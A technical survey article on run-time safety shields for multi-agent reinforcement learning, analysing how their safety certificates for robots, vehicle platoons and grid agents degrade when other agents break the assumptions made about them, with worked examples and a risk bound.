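# Run-time shields for multi-agent policies: do their safety certificates hold when the model of other agents is wrong?

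## What is a run-time shield, and what does its certificate promise?

A run-time shield is a software component that sits between a decision-making program and the machine, real or simulated, that the program controls. The shield checks each action the program proposes against a model of the world. If, according to the model, the system can still stay safe after the action, the shield allows it; otherwise, the shield blocks or replaces it. Engineers use shields mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Some of the actions it tries will do harm, and penalties in the reward make that harm rarer but don't rule it out. A shield is meant to rule it out, and comes with a safety certificate, which is a proved statement that the shielded system stays safe, either always or with at least a stated probability,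 provided that certain assumptions are true.

When several robots, vehicles or programs share an environment, some of those assumptions are about how the other agents behave. These tend to be the least reliable, because the shield's designer rarely controls the other agents and may know little about them.

The idea came from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, and may be too complicated to verify. A small circuit attached to its output can still ensure that the two roads never have green together, and that both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The paper requires correctness (the combined system obeys the rules whatever the controller does) and minimum interference (the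 circuit changes the output only when it must). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts such a component around a learning agent, where it works during and after training.

### Policies, states and other agents

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The process also includes a reward, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it assigns a probability to each available action.

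With several agents the model becomes a Markov game. All the agents choose at the same moment, and the transition depends on the joint action, which is the list of everyone's choices. From the point of view of a single agent i, though, a game can be folded back into a decision process. If the others follow fixed policies, then

Pᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), s′),

where the sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of actions open to the others, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that they choose that combination in state s. The behaviour of the others has disappeared into the transition probabilities. Anyone who writes down Pᵢ has therefore made a claim about the other agents, even if the word "agent" occurs nowhere in the model.

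Here, safety means that the system never reaches an unsafe state. This definition also covers rules about timing, such as "a valve that opens stays open for three seconds", if the state records how long the valve has been open.

### How to compute a shield

The designer first builds a finite model, which can be much less detailed than the world. For an absolute guarantee, the model can record only which transitions are possible and omit their probabilities. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) define this reduced model as containing the transition (s, a, s′) if and only if P(s, a, s′) is greater than zero.

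Next, the designer treats the model as a game between two players. One player picks the agent's actions. The other, the environment player, picks everything the agent does not control. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), this includes sensor data and the movement of other agents. The environment player wins if the game ever enters an unsafe state. It is free to choose the worst case so that the game covers all cases, even though the real environment need not be hostile.

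*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to solve the game by working backwards from the unsafe states. The algorithm lists these states, then adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment player has a reply that leads to a state already on the list. It repeats this step until a round adds nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, and from each of them the agent can stay safe forever. The search takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, which grows exponentially with the number of variables or agents.

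The shield is then a single rule that, in a state of the winning region, allows an action only if every next state possible under the model is also in that region. The shield can apply this rule before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of acceptable actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unacceptable choice.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why the rule has to account for more than the next step. The tank holds 100 litres. Its inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second while the valve is open, its outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The computed shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but if the valve opened, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would bring the level to 100, and the valve could not be closed sooner.

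### Two agents in a corridor

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the multi-agent case with a corridor of six cells. A blue agent stands in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each can step left, step right or stay, and each earns a reward for reaching an end of the corridor. When the two are adjacent with blue on the left, three joint actions (blue's choice first) cause a collision: (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay). The second would make the agents swap cells, which also counts as a collision.

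If the agents propose (stay, left), orange would step into blue's cell, so the shield replaces the pair with (stay, stay) and gives orange a small penalty. It changes only orange's action, following a rule that it should override as few agents as possible. This shield is centralised, meaning that a single component can override every agent. It can always choose (stay, stay), which never causes a crash, so all 30 arrangements with the agents in different cells are safe starting points.

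Now change one thing. Let the shield control blue only, and let orange move as it likes. Is any starting point still safe?

The backward search settles this in five rounds. When blue is on the left, the first round finds one dangerous arrangement, with blue in cell 1 and orange in cell 2, because blue is against the wall and orange can step left. The second round adds the two arrangements with orange in cell 3. If blue is in cell 2, its only move that avoids an immediate crash is to cell 1, and orange can follow to cell 2. If blue is already in cell 1, staying there lets orange move to cell 2, while stepping right risks meeting orange in that same cell. The third round adds the three arrangements with orange in cell 4, the fourth adds the four with orange in cell 5, and the fifth adds the five with orange in cell 6. All fifteen arrangements with blue on the left are therefore dangerous, and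 by symmetry so are the fifteen with blue on the right, which leaves the winning region empty.

Informally, orange walks left and blue cannot get past it. Within five steps, blue runs out of cells. Even seeing each of orange's moves in advance would not help blue, because orange's plan is the same whatever blue does.

The result reverses if we assume that orange never enters a cell that blue currently occupies. Blue can then stand still indefinitely, so all 30 arrangements are safe again, and the shield only has to stop blue from stepping towards orange when orange is one or two cells away. Blue's whole certificate therefore depends on this one assumption about orange, which blue's shield cannot enforce.

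The same thing happens in less artificial settings. Brorholt and colleagues consider a platoon of cars in which each car has its own shield and must keep a safe distance from the car in front. Without further assumptions, no such shield exists for a car with another behind it, because the car cannot prevent a crash from behind, and after a crash it can no longer control its distance to the car ahead. They therefore design each shield under the assumption that the car behind will not hit the shielded car.

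### Why a proof about a model can hold in the world

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a provable guarantee applies to the model, not to the actual system. An absolute guarantee also holds for the actual system if the model allows everything the other agents really do.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in a state in the winning region. By construction, at least one action passes the shield there, so the shield never gets stuck. After any action that passes, every response the model allows leads to another state in the winning region. By assumption, the real response is one of these, so the real next state is also in the winning region, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. Since the winning region contains no unsafe state, the system never reaches one.

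This argument does not depend on how often the other agents make a given move, why they make it, or whether they are learning, conspiring or broken. It covers an orange agent that works against blue as well as one that moves at random, so long as each single move is in the model. The model must also include everything the rest of the environment can do, such as the effects of wind and walls. The same argument explains why a shield built for the stripped-down model, which records only which transitions are possible, also works for the original decision process, as Brorholt and colleagues prove. The decision process cannot produce a transition to which it gives probability zero.

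Conversely, a single move outside the model stops the proof at that step. The system may still land in a safe state by luck, but the certificate no longer guarantees this. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their construction, proving that the system can violate the specification only after the environment does something the model excludes. The game they solve counts such an event as a win for the agent, which is reasonable because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. In their water-tank example, they merge all the situations that follow such an event into one "paradise" state from which the agent always wins. Once the system reaches that state, a shield that follows the construction exactly allows every action from then on, unless the implementer adds a reset.

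Designers can guard against a wrong model by making it allow for more behaviour, but the shield then forbids more actions. In the tank example, if the pump can really deliver 3 litres a second, the shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level may be 102 in a tank that holds 100. A cautious designer who allowed for 5 litres a second would have to forbid opening the valve above 84 litres, and the controller would lose the use of that part of the tank even if the pump never exceeded 2. The corridor is the extreme case, where allowing for everything orange might do leaves no shield at all. Designers therefore have a reason to leave out behaviour they consider far-fetched. The same trade-off arises outside finite games. Control barrier functions, which keep a continuously moving system inside a safe set by limiting how fast it may approach the edge, also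 need some bound on what others can do.

### Three different promises

The certificates discussed so far are absolute, meaning they promise that the system never reaches an unsafe state. Könighofer and colleagues doubt that this is always attainable. They give the example of a drone that may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that fly very irregularly. An absolute shield must treat a one-in-a-million manoeuvre like a common one, so it may block nearly every action.

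*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced the probabilistic shield, which makes a weaker promise. The model keeps its probabilities, and the shield aims to keep the violation probability, the chance of reaching an unsafe state, below some threshold. The promise usually covers a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, because an event with a small but constant chance at every step will eventually happen.

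The name can mislead, however, because many probabilistic shields judge each action by itself, and small risks add up. Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example in which action A is harmless, action B leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1, and the specification tolerates a total probability of 0.1. A shield could permit B on the grounds that the agent can still meet the specification by choosing A from then on. The same reasoning would permit B at every step, and an agent that takes B four times reaches the unsafe state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

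Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this is a general defect of the common "δ-shields", which block an action if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. Such shields do not guarantee any bound on the overall risk. The paper also proves that no shield can both guarantee the bound and leave every safe policy unchanged. In its counterexample, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the tolerated violation probability is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action only in the first room has a violation probability of exactly 0.5, which is within the limit, and so does a policy that takes it only in the second. A shield that interferes with neither policy must permit the disastrous action in both rooms, so it also permits a policy that always takes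 that action and is certain to violate safety. This happens because the shield observes only the current run, while the bound applies to the probability of a violation across all possible runs. Readers of a certificate should therefore check that its bound was proved for whole runs.

Both promises assume that the model is correct. In practice the probabilities are often estimated from data, which leads to a third promise, a bound on the violation probability that holds with a stated confidence. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample the environment repeatedly, compute an interval for each transition probability, and build a robust shield, which keeps the bound for every set of probabilities within the intervals. In "at most 1% violations, with 95% confidence", the 95% means that the sampling procedure yields intervals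 containing the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, not that 95% of runs are covered. If the intervals from a particular data set miss the true probabilities, the 1% bound is not guaranteed for any run.

In experiments on three small simulated tasks, shields that ignored the uncertainty and used the best single estimate of each probability often missed the required safety level when samples were few or moderate in number, while the robust shields met it. The exact rates are rough because each measurement used 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three random seeds. When data were scarce, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could be built.

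When the data come from an environment with other agents, the intervals describe how those agents behaved during sampling, so the stated confidence does not cover their later behavior.

### Two ways for the model to be wrong

A model mismatch is any difference between the other agents' modeled behavior and their actual behavior. There are two kinds of mismatch, and which certificates are affected depends on the kind.

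Suppose blue's model gives orange a 1% chance of stepping into blue's cell when the two are adjacent, but the true chance is 3%. This error in the probability doesn't affect an absolute certificate, because the model includes the move as a possibility and the shield guards against it. A probability bound computed with the 1% figure may be too low.

Suppose instead that the model treats the step as impossible, but orange takes it once in ten thousand encounters. This unmodelled behaviour voids the absolute certificate, however rare it is. How much it undermines a probability bound depends on how often orange takes the step and what happens next, so a very rare step may change the true risk only slightly.

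The two kinds also differ in what data can establish. More samples narrow the estimate of a probability, but as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, samples cannot show that a move never happens. With the type of interval they use, at 95% confidence for a single transition, a move that never appears in a thousand observations could still have a probability of up to about 0.37%. If it never appears in twenty thousand, the upper limit falls to about 0.018%, and no number of observations brings it to zero.

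A common workaround, which they use in some of their experiments, is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With enough samples, one can then be sure, at the stated confidence, that none has been missed. This assumption may be reasonable for wind or a slippery floor. For other agents, it means that any action an agent might take in a given situation has at least the minimum probability. If the minimum is one in a thousand, the orange agent violates the assumption by stepping into blue's cell once in ten thousand encounters.

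## What do multi-agent shields assume about the other agents?

In the corridor, a shield can protect blue if it controls both agents, but not if it controls only blue. The main shields for several agents are designed on the assumption that the other agents are shielded too, either by the same shield or by matching ones of their own. The designer then has to ask only whether every agent complies, not what an unknown agent might do. A non-compliant agent is one that does not follow the rule, shield or promise that the certificate attributes to it, so its moves can fall outside the model.

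How many other agents then lose their protection depends on how the shields coordinate.

### One shield over every agent

The corridor shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues corrects unsafe joint actions before any agent moves, so its certificate requires every agent to communicate with the shield instantly and carry out the action the shield returns.

The paper tests this on four grid maps, where two agents have to reach their targets without colliding. The agents learn by CQ-learning, in which each takes account of the other only where conflicts arise. After 1,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the evaluation, depending on the map, while the shielded agents had none. With a simpler learner, raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield did not reliably eliminate them, and on two maps the agents stopped reaching their targets.

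The centralised shield slowed the agents slightly on one map, from 11.0 steps to 12.1, and on the other three maps the shielded agents were faster than the unshielded ones. But shield synthesis failed on these maps with more than two agents.

For larger groups, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into blocks, each with its own "factored" shield. An agent that reaches a border requests to leave one block and join the next. It crosses only if both shields approve, and otherwise stays where it is. In a simulation with four agents and a different learner, unshielded training produced about 207 collisions over 20,000 episodes in one layout and about 14,419 in another. Training with factored shields produced none in either layout. One drawback is that agents sometimes have to wait at borders. On one of the grid maps, journeys averaged 14.0 steps, compared with 12.0 under the centralised shield.

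If one agent ignores a centralised shield's corrections, the joint action that takes effect combines that agent's own action with the actions the shield selected for the others. The shield never checked that combination, so no agent has a safety guarantee.

A factored shield should fail more locally. Each block's shield allows for a neighbouring block refusing entry to one of its agents, but not for an agent that enters without approval. If blue is in cell 3 and orange requests entry from cell 4, the shield for cells 1 to 3 refuses, and blue's safety depends on orange complying. An agent that enters anyway voids that block's certificate, but not those of blocks it cannot reach. This is an inference from the construction, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do not test it.

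### Simulating everyone's brakes

*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) presents multi-agent model predictive shielding, which avoids solving a large game in advance. The method gives each robot a backup policy, a simple trusted controller. In the experiments, this controller brakes as hard as possible and then keeps the robot at rest.

At each step, the shield simulates all the robots making one move under their learned policies and then switching to their backup policies. If they all come to rest without a collision, the state after the move is "recoverable" and the robots take the learned actions. If some do not, the shield assigns them the backup policy and simulates again, because one robot's braking can endanger another. In the paper's illustration, the middle robot of three has to brake for an obstacle. This puts it in the path of the robot on the right, which then has to brake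 as well, while the robot on the left carries on.

The search takes little compute because a robot that has moved to its backup stays there for the rest of the search, so the shield doesn't have to try all 2ᴺ combinations for N robots. If the search fails, all the robots brake. This is always safe under the model because the previous state was recoverable, which by definition means that braking all the robots would work.

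The experiments used three or four agents with three or four obstacles, and ran 500 episodes for each setting. With four agents and four obstacles, the learned policies alone kept fewer than half of the agents safe for a whole episode. With the shield, every agent was safe in every episode. In the three-agent settings, shielded agents reached their goals nearly as often as unshielded ones, but with four agents they reached them much less often. A cruder shield, which makes all the agents brake whenever one must, was equally safe, but in many cases agents reached their goals only about a tenth as often.

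The certificate assumes that the simulation is exact and that every robot will brake when told to, in this step and all later ones. Suppose two robots are moving in line at speed 1, and the distance between them exceeds the required margin by 0.05. The limits in the paper's experiments allow a deceleration of 1. If both robots brake, each travels 0.5 before stopping and the distance between them stays the same, so the state is recoverable in the simulation. But if the leader brakes for an obstacle and the follower keeps its speed, the distance shrinks by t²/2 after time t. The extra 0.05 is gone at t ≈ 0.32, or about 13 of the simulator's time steps, while the leader is still moving.

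Zhang and colleagues count the system as permanently safe once all the robots are at rest and apart, but this is true only if they all stay at rest. The backup policy keeps a stopped robot in place even if a non-compliant robot is heading towards it, so the two can collide.

### Separate shields that need no communication

Both the centralised shield and the braking shield need every agent's proposed action before any agent moves. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes this requirement by splitting a centralised shield into one shield per agent.

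The split has to meet two conditions. First, every combination of the agents' individually permitted actions must be safe. Melcer and colleagues call such a shield Cartesian. A rule that an even number of agents must choose a particular action is hard to split this way, because no agent can tell on its own whether its choice makes the number even. Second, each shield must be able to compute its next internal state from what all the agents observe, without information about the other agents' actions.

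For every state of the centralised shield and every possible observation, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action. It then tries adding actions to each agent's list, one at a time, and keeps an addition only if every new combination is safe and the next shield state remains identifiable.

In the corridor, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, six of the nine joint actions are safe. If the algorithm starts from (stay, stay), it can add only "left" for blue and "right" for orange. Each agent then has two options, which together allow four of the six safe joint actions. The algorithm excludes the two in which both agents move in the same direction, because one agent would enter the other's cell, which is safe only if the other agent moves away.

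If the algorithm starts from (left, left) instead, blue's list contains only "left", while orange's contains every action. Orange has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way. Only blue can break the rules in this state, and if it stays put, orange may legally step left into it. The roles change when blue is at the wall in cell 1 and orange is in cell 2. Blue has nowhere to go, so no shield can let orange step left, and blue's safety depends on orange obeying that restriction.

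The certificate therefore assumes that every agent uses the matching shield and takes only the actions on its list. Melcer and colleagues report 100% safety with these shields in several tasks, and performance comparable to that of centralised shields. If the centralised shield already meets both conditions, the split is as permissive as a decentralised shield can be. Otherwise, the split can exclude safe joint actions.

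### Looking a few steps ahead

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) addresses the waiting at borders that factored shields cause. At each step, the algorithm groups agents that are close together and assigns each group one shield, which controls the group's joint action. Shields merge when agents approach each other and split when they separate.

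The algorithm solves the safety game for only the next k steps so that it is fast enough to run during operation, and it computes a new shield when the old one expires. This weakens the certificate even if every agent complies. In the water-tank example, a shield computed for only the next two seconds would permit opening the valve at 94 litres, because the levels in those two seconds, 96 and 98, are both safe. By the time an unsafe level falls within the two-second window, the valve can no longer close soon enough to prevent it.

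Xiao and colleagues state that every action is safe and argue that some shield always covers each agent for the next k steps. But they do not show that a safe action will still exist when the next shield takes over. Brorholt and colleagues similarly object that a k-step lookahead does not guarantee safety indefinitely. A designer could close this gap by requiring each plan to end in a state that all agents can maintain forever, such as being at rest, as Zhang and colleagues do.

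In simulations where the shields had the correct equations of motion, the shielded agents had no collisions in ten test runs in two tasks with 4, 8 or 12 agents. Agents trained with the same algorithm but with only a collision penalty instead of a shield averaged 38.2 collisions in one task and 43.5 in the other when there were 12 agents. A rival method based on control barrier functions also had no collisions, but its rewards with 12 agents were somewhat lower.

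One of the tasks includes "adversary" agents, whose goals oppose those of the other agents. The shields monitor and correct them like all the others, so the task doesn't test non-compliance.

The paper also tests a learned model, a small neural network trained on 300,000 samples of simulated experience to predict an agent's next position from its current position, velocity and action. With this model, the safety rate stayed above 90% and dropped by at most 5% as the number of agents rose from four to eight. This result is much weaker than it may sound, because the rate is a proportion of time steps rather than whole runs, so a rate of 95% would mean a collision in one step out of twenty. (The printed formula counts steps with a collision, apparently by mistake.) Xiao and colleagues also removed the braking action in this experiment, so the learned model may not be the only reason that safety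 was no longer perfect. They acknowledge that their proof does not cover accumulating errors in the model.

If an agent ignores its shield's corrections, the damage should at first be limited to its current group, since the shields of distant groups don't depend on it. But groups form by proximity, so as the agent moves, it joins new groups whose shields then rely on corrections it ignores.

### Promises in a fixed order

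The shields of Brorholt and colleagues rely on assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a whole system safe from local proofs. Each local proof may assume that other components meet their guarantees. The shields need no communication during operation, and each takes only seconds to compute.

This kind of reasoning is easy to get wrong. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. Each shield might assume that the other agent will play 0 and so allow its own agent to play 1. Each argument looks sound on its own, but together they permit (1, 1).

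Brorholt and colleagues prevent such circles by ordering the agents. Each agent may rely only on the promises of earlier agents, so agent 1 must keep its promise without relying on any other agent. To compute the shield for agent i, the designer removes from the model all behaviour in which an earlier agent breaks its promise, reduces what remains to the variables agent i can observe, and solves the usual safety game. If every agent has such a shield, and the shields always leave at least one joint action available, the whole system is safe.

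The cars in the ten-car platoon are numbered from back to front. Car 10, in the lead, drives at random, while cars 1 to 9 have shields. Each shielded car must keep its distance to the car in front between 0 and 200 metres. Once a second, a car chooses to brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. After a crash, both cars stop and no longer respond to control.

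Computing a centralised shield was impractical even for three cars, with less than 3% of the computation complete after 12 hours. With the maximum distance cut to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. For the full range, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same design serves all nine cars.

Brorholt and colleagues observed no violations in the shielded runs. The best shielded policies kept an average gap of about 29 metres, judging by the total cost the paper reports. The best unshielded policy kept it under 19 metres by risking a crash. Some of the difference may come from the training method rather than the shield, because each shielded car learned to minimise only its own gap.

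#### Removing one shield from the platoon

Now replace car 4 with an unshielded car. What happens to the other eight certificates?

Car 5 loses its certificate directly because its shield relies on car 4 not hitting it. If car 4 hits it and car 6 drives on at 10 m/s, the gap between cars 5 and 6 exceeds 200 metres within about twenty seconds, which violates the specification.

The certificates of cars 6 to 9 lapse too, because each car relies on the guarantee of the car behind it. This doesn't necessarily put them in physical danger, since they can drive away from the wreck behind them. But the model also lets them reverse, and sometimes they must. If car 10 backs up, car 9 has to back up to avoid it, then car 8, and so on down to car 6. Car 5 would normally back up as well, but the wreck can't, so car 6 may hit it and stop. Car 7 may then hit car 6, and the collisions can continue up the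 platoon. If the model didn't allow reversing, the collisions would end with car 5, though the later certificates would still lapse.

The remaining cars, 1 to 3, are behind the unshielded car. Their shields do not rely on any car in front, and the theorem treats the cars in front as part of the environment, which can do anything the full model allows, including crashing and stopping instantly. If the shields follow the definition exactly, they leave room for such a stop, and cars 1 to 3 keep their certificates. At 20 m/s, for example, car 3 needs 100 metres to brake to a halt.

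The answer changes if the local model allows the car in front only its three normal accelerations. Two cars that brake equally hard from the same speed keep their distance, so a shield based on this model can accept a much shorter gap. If car 4 then hits car 5 and stops instantly, car 3 may run into it, followed by cars 2 and 1. Whether the cars behind car 4 also crash depends on which local model was used to synthesize the shield, which Brorholt and colleagues do not specify.

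How many certificates still hold also depends on which car is unshielded. If it is car 9, just behind the leader, no other shield relies on its promise, so all eight remaining certificates hold, again provided that the local model includes sudden stops. If it is car 1, at the back, none of the eight hold.

The paper's other case study is a chemical plant, where production units depend on the units that feed them. Ten units each have a 50-litre tank, and unit 9 must never run empty because it supplies a consumer. Its external supplier alone cannot meet the consumer's peak demand, so its shield relies on other units not running dry. Every open pipe carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres a second. If the units that feed unit 9 ran dry while the consumer drew through two pipes, unit 9 would lose between 1.15 and 4.15 litres a second, and its shield could not stop even a full tank from emptying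 in 12 to 43 seconds.

### Contracts that the designer checks as a whole

A fixed order does not suit every task, because agents sometimes have to rely on each other. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore check all the promises together. They call a set of promises, one for each agent, a contract. Each promise is a rule about behaviour over time, such as "always play 0".

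To check a contract, the algorithm extends each state of the model with a record of whether every agent has kept its promise so far. In each extended state, it looks for a list of permitted actions for each agent, such that any combination of actions from these lists keeps all the promises and leads to a state where such lists exist again. It removes states that have no such lists, using the same kind of backward search as for an ordinary shield. The contract passes if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the overall safety rule. It is sound for the agents to rely on each other's promises because the algorithm has checked every combination of actions that the lists permit.

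The paper's example is the game in which only (1, 1) is unsafe. Suppose the team's reward is highest at (1, 0), where agent 1 plays 1 and agent 2 plays 0. A shield that allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does must restrict both agents to 0, which rules out (1, 0). If agent 2 commits to always playing 0, agent 1 can choose freely and the team can play (1, 0).

The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues could produce the same lists, but it could equally favour agent 2 and lose (1, 0), because it doesn't use rewards. Adalat and colleagues instead collect many certified contracts before training. During training, they try the contracts for a few episodes at a time and favour those under which the team receives more reward.

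If agent 2 breaks its promise while agent 1 is playing 1, as the reward encourages, the result is (1, 1), which is unsafe. Agent 1's shield cannot prevent this, because it allows action 1 on the assumption that agent 2 will keep its promise. If agent 1 kept playing 1 and agent 2 broke its promise with an independent probability of 1% at each step, the chance of an unsafe outcome within a hundred steps would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The cautious shield that restricts both agents to 0 rules out the safe outcome (1, 0), but the same lapses would be harmless under it because (0, 1) is also safe.

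Even a harmless breach of the contract voids the certificate. If agent 2 plays 1 while agent 1 happens to play 0, nothing unsafe occurs, but the record, by construction, permanently marks the promise as broken. The system has then left the set of states for which the shields are defined, so the certificate no longer covers either agent, and the designer has to decide separately what the shields should do next.

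The same dependence appears in a less abstract task called Pressure Plate. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. A cautious shield has to keep the runner away from the doors unless the other two agents promise to hold them open. If one of them then walks off its plate, the door shuts behind the runner, which violates the safety rule even though the runner has done nothing wrong.

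Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments, with three runs per setting. In three environments, including Pressure Plate, no set of cautious individual shields could enforce the chosen safety rule while leaving every agent an action to take. Certified contracts existed in all six but were often rare. In the small version of the car platoon, for example, 22 of 12,001 candidates passed. Where the cautious shields could be used, contracts raised the team's reward closer to that of a centrally controlled team.

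### How far does one failure spread?

The published experiments provide little evidence about non-compliance. ElSayed-Aly, Zhang, Xiao, Brorholt, Adalat and their colleagues ran their experiments either with shields covering every agent they were designed to control or with no shields at all. Some agents, such as the lead car in the platoon, act without a shield, but the model already includes everything they can do. Xiao and colleagues' runs with a learned model violated an assumption about how agents move, not whether they comply.

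The following comparison of ordered and circular reliance is an inference from the proofs. With ordered promises, if agent k breaks its promise, the assumptions of later agents no longer hold, but those of earlier agents do. Anyone who knows the order can therefore tell which certificates still hold. The theorem for circular contracts requires every joint action to come from the permitted lists, so a single breach by any agent ends the guarantee for the whole team.

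An agent can lose its certificate and still be safe, however. In Pressure Plate, the runner depends on the holders, but the holders can stay on their plates whatever the runner does. A runner that ignored its shield would put its own way back at risk without making either holder break its promise. But the method certifies all three promises together, so finding out which ones survive would require repeating the calculation without the runner's shield, a check that a later section describes.

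The physical spread should be worst where the reliance actually forms a circle. If the platoon drove on a ring road, with each car relying on the one behind, an ordered proof would have no rearmost car to start from, but a circular contract might certify the whole ring. One unshielded car would then undermine the car in front of it, which would undermine the next, until the failure reached every car. In the straight platoon, the failure can reach only the cars ahead of the unshielded one.

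| Shield | Assumption about the other agents | If one agent does not comply | Price in lost behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | All submit their actions and accept corrections | The shield has not checked the joint action that results, so no agent has a guarantee | Small on two-agent maps, but synthesis failed there for more than two agents |
| Factored | All wait for approval before changing blocks | The blocks that the agent occupies or enters lose their guarantee | Waiting at borders |
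| Model predictive (MAMPS) | All brake when told to, and stay at rest | Braking or parked robots can be hit | Fewer goals reached, especially with four agents |
| Decentralised | All carry matching shields and stay within their lists | Agents with the right of way can legally move into one that fails to yield | Some safe joint actions, such as both agents moving the same way |
| Dynamic, with limited lookahead | All members of a group accept corrections | The current group loses its guarantee, as does each group the agent joins later | Small in simulation, but safety beyond the lookahead is unproven |
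| Ordered assume-guarantee | All earlier agents keep their promises | Agents later in the order lose their guarantee, while earlier ones keep it | Longer gaps between cars, and no mutual reliance |
| Circular contracts | All agents keep their promises | The certificate lapses for the whole team | Whatever the chosen contract forbids, though the best safe policy can survive |

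## How much does the risk rise when the model is slightly wrong?

When an agent breaks a promise, the certificates that rely on it no longer hold, but this doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. If the other agents stay within the model almost all the time, the shielded system should also stay safe almost all the time. A short calculation quantifies this relationship.

### A bound on the added risk

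For a given state and action, let P be the probability the model assigns to each possible next state, and let Q be the true probability. The L1 distance between them is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between P and Q. If the model gives two next states probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2, because the sum counts the 0.1 difference at each state. Let η be the largest L1 distance over all states and permitted actions.

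Now fix a policy. Let Vₖ(s) be the probability, under the model, of reaching an unsafe state within k steps of state s, and let Wₖ(s) be the same probability in the real world. For each action a,

Wₖ − Vₖ = Σ Q(s, a, s′) · [Wₖ₋₁(s′) − Vₖ₋₁(s′)] + Σ [Q(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)] · Vₖ₋₁(s′).

The first sum averages the gaps with one fewer step remaining, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The second sum is the effect of moving at most η/2 of probability between states. Since V lies between 0 and 1, this sum is at most η/2. Each step therefore widens the gap by at most η/2, and over T steps the violation probability rises by at most Tη/2. This bound holds for every policy the shield permits, including the most dangerous one.

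*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) proves a version of this bound in which η measures how much the next outcome may depend on past events that the model leaves out. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the same term in their analysis of robust shields. They write it as Tη because they measure the mismatch by total variation, which is half the L1 distance.

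Suppose a car's shield uses a model in which the car in the next lane never cuts in. That car actually cuts in with probability 0.001 at each step, and every cut-in causes a collision. The model's probabilities for "no cut-in" and "cut-in" are each off by 0.001, so η is 0.002. Over 100 steps, the bound allows the violation probability to rise by up to 100 × 0.002 / 2 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The true risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

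The bound is slightly too high because it adds up the risk of every step, even though a car can crash only once. We can get a tighter bound by comparing the model and the real world when both use the same random draws as far as possible. At each step, if the two have not yet diverged, they do so with probability at most η/2. The added risk is at most the probability that they diverge within T steps, which is at most 1 − (1 − η/2)ᵀ. In this example, that bound equals the true added risk.

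By the same argument, a certificate of "safe forever" can become one of "safe for this long, with this probability", but only if someone knows the rate of unmodelled behaviour. If the probability that at least one agent makes a move outside the model is at most 0.001 at each step, whatever has happened before, the system stays safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. This lower bound falls to about 37% for 1,000 steps and to zero with no time limit.

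The added risk is smaller when mismatches can occur at only some steps. If the other car is alongside for at most 20 of the 100 steps, the added risk is at most 2 percentage points. The risk also falls when few mismatches cause harm. If only one cut-in in ten leads to a collision and the rest change nothing, the risk over all 100 steps is about 1%. More neighbours raise the risk, because each adds its own chance of deviating. With ten cars that each cut in independently with probability 0.001 per step, at least one does so within 100 steps in about 63% of runs.

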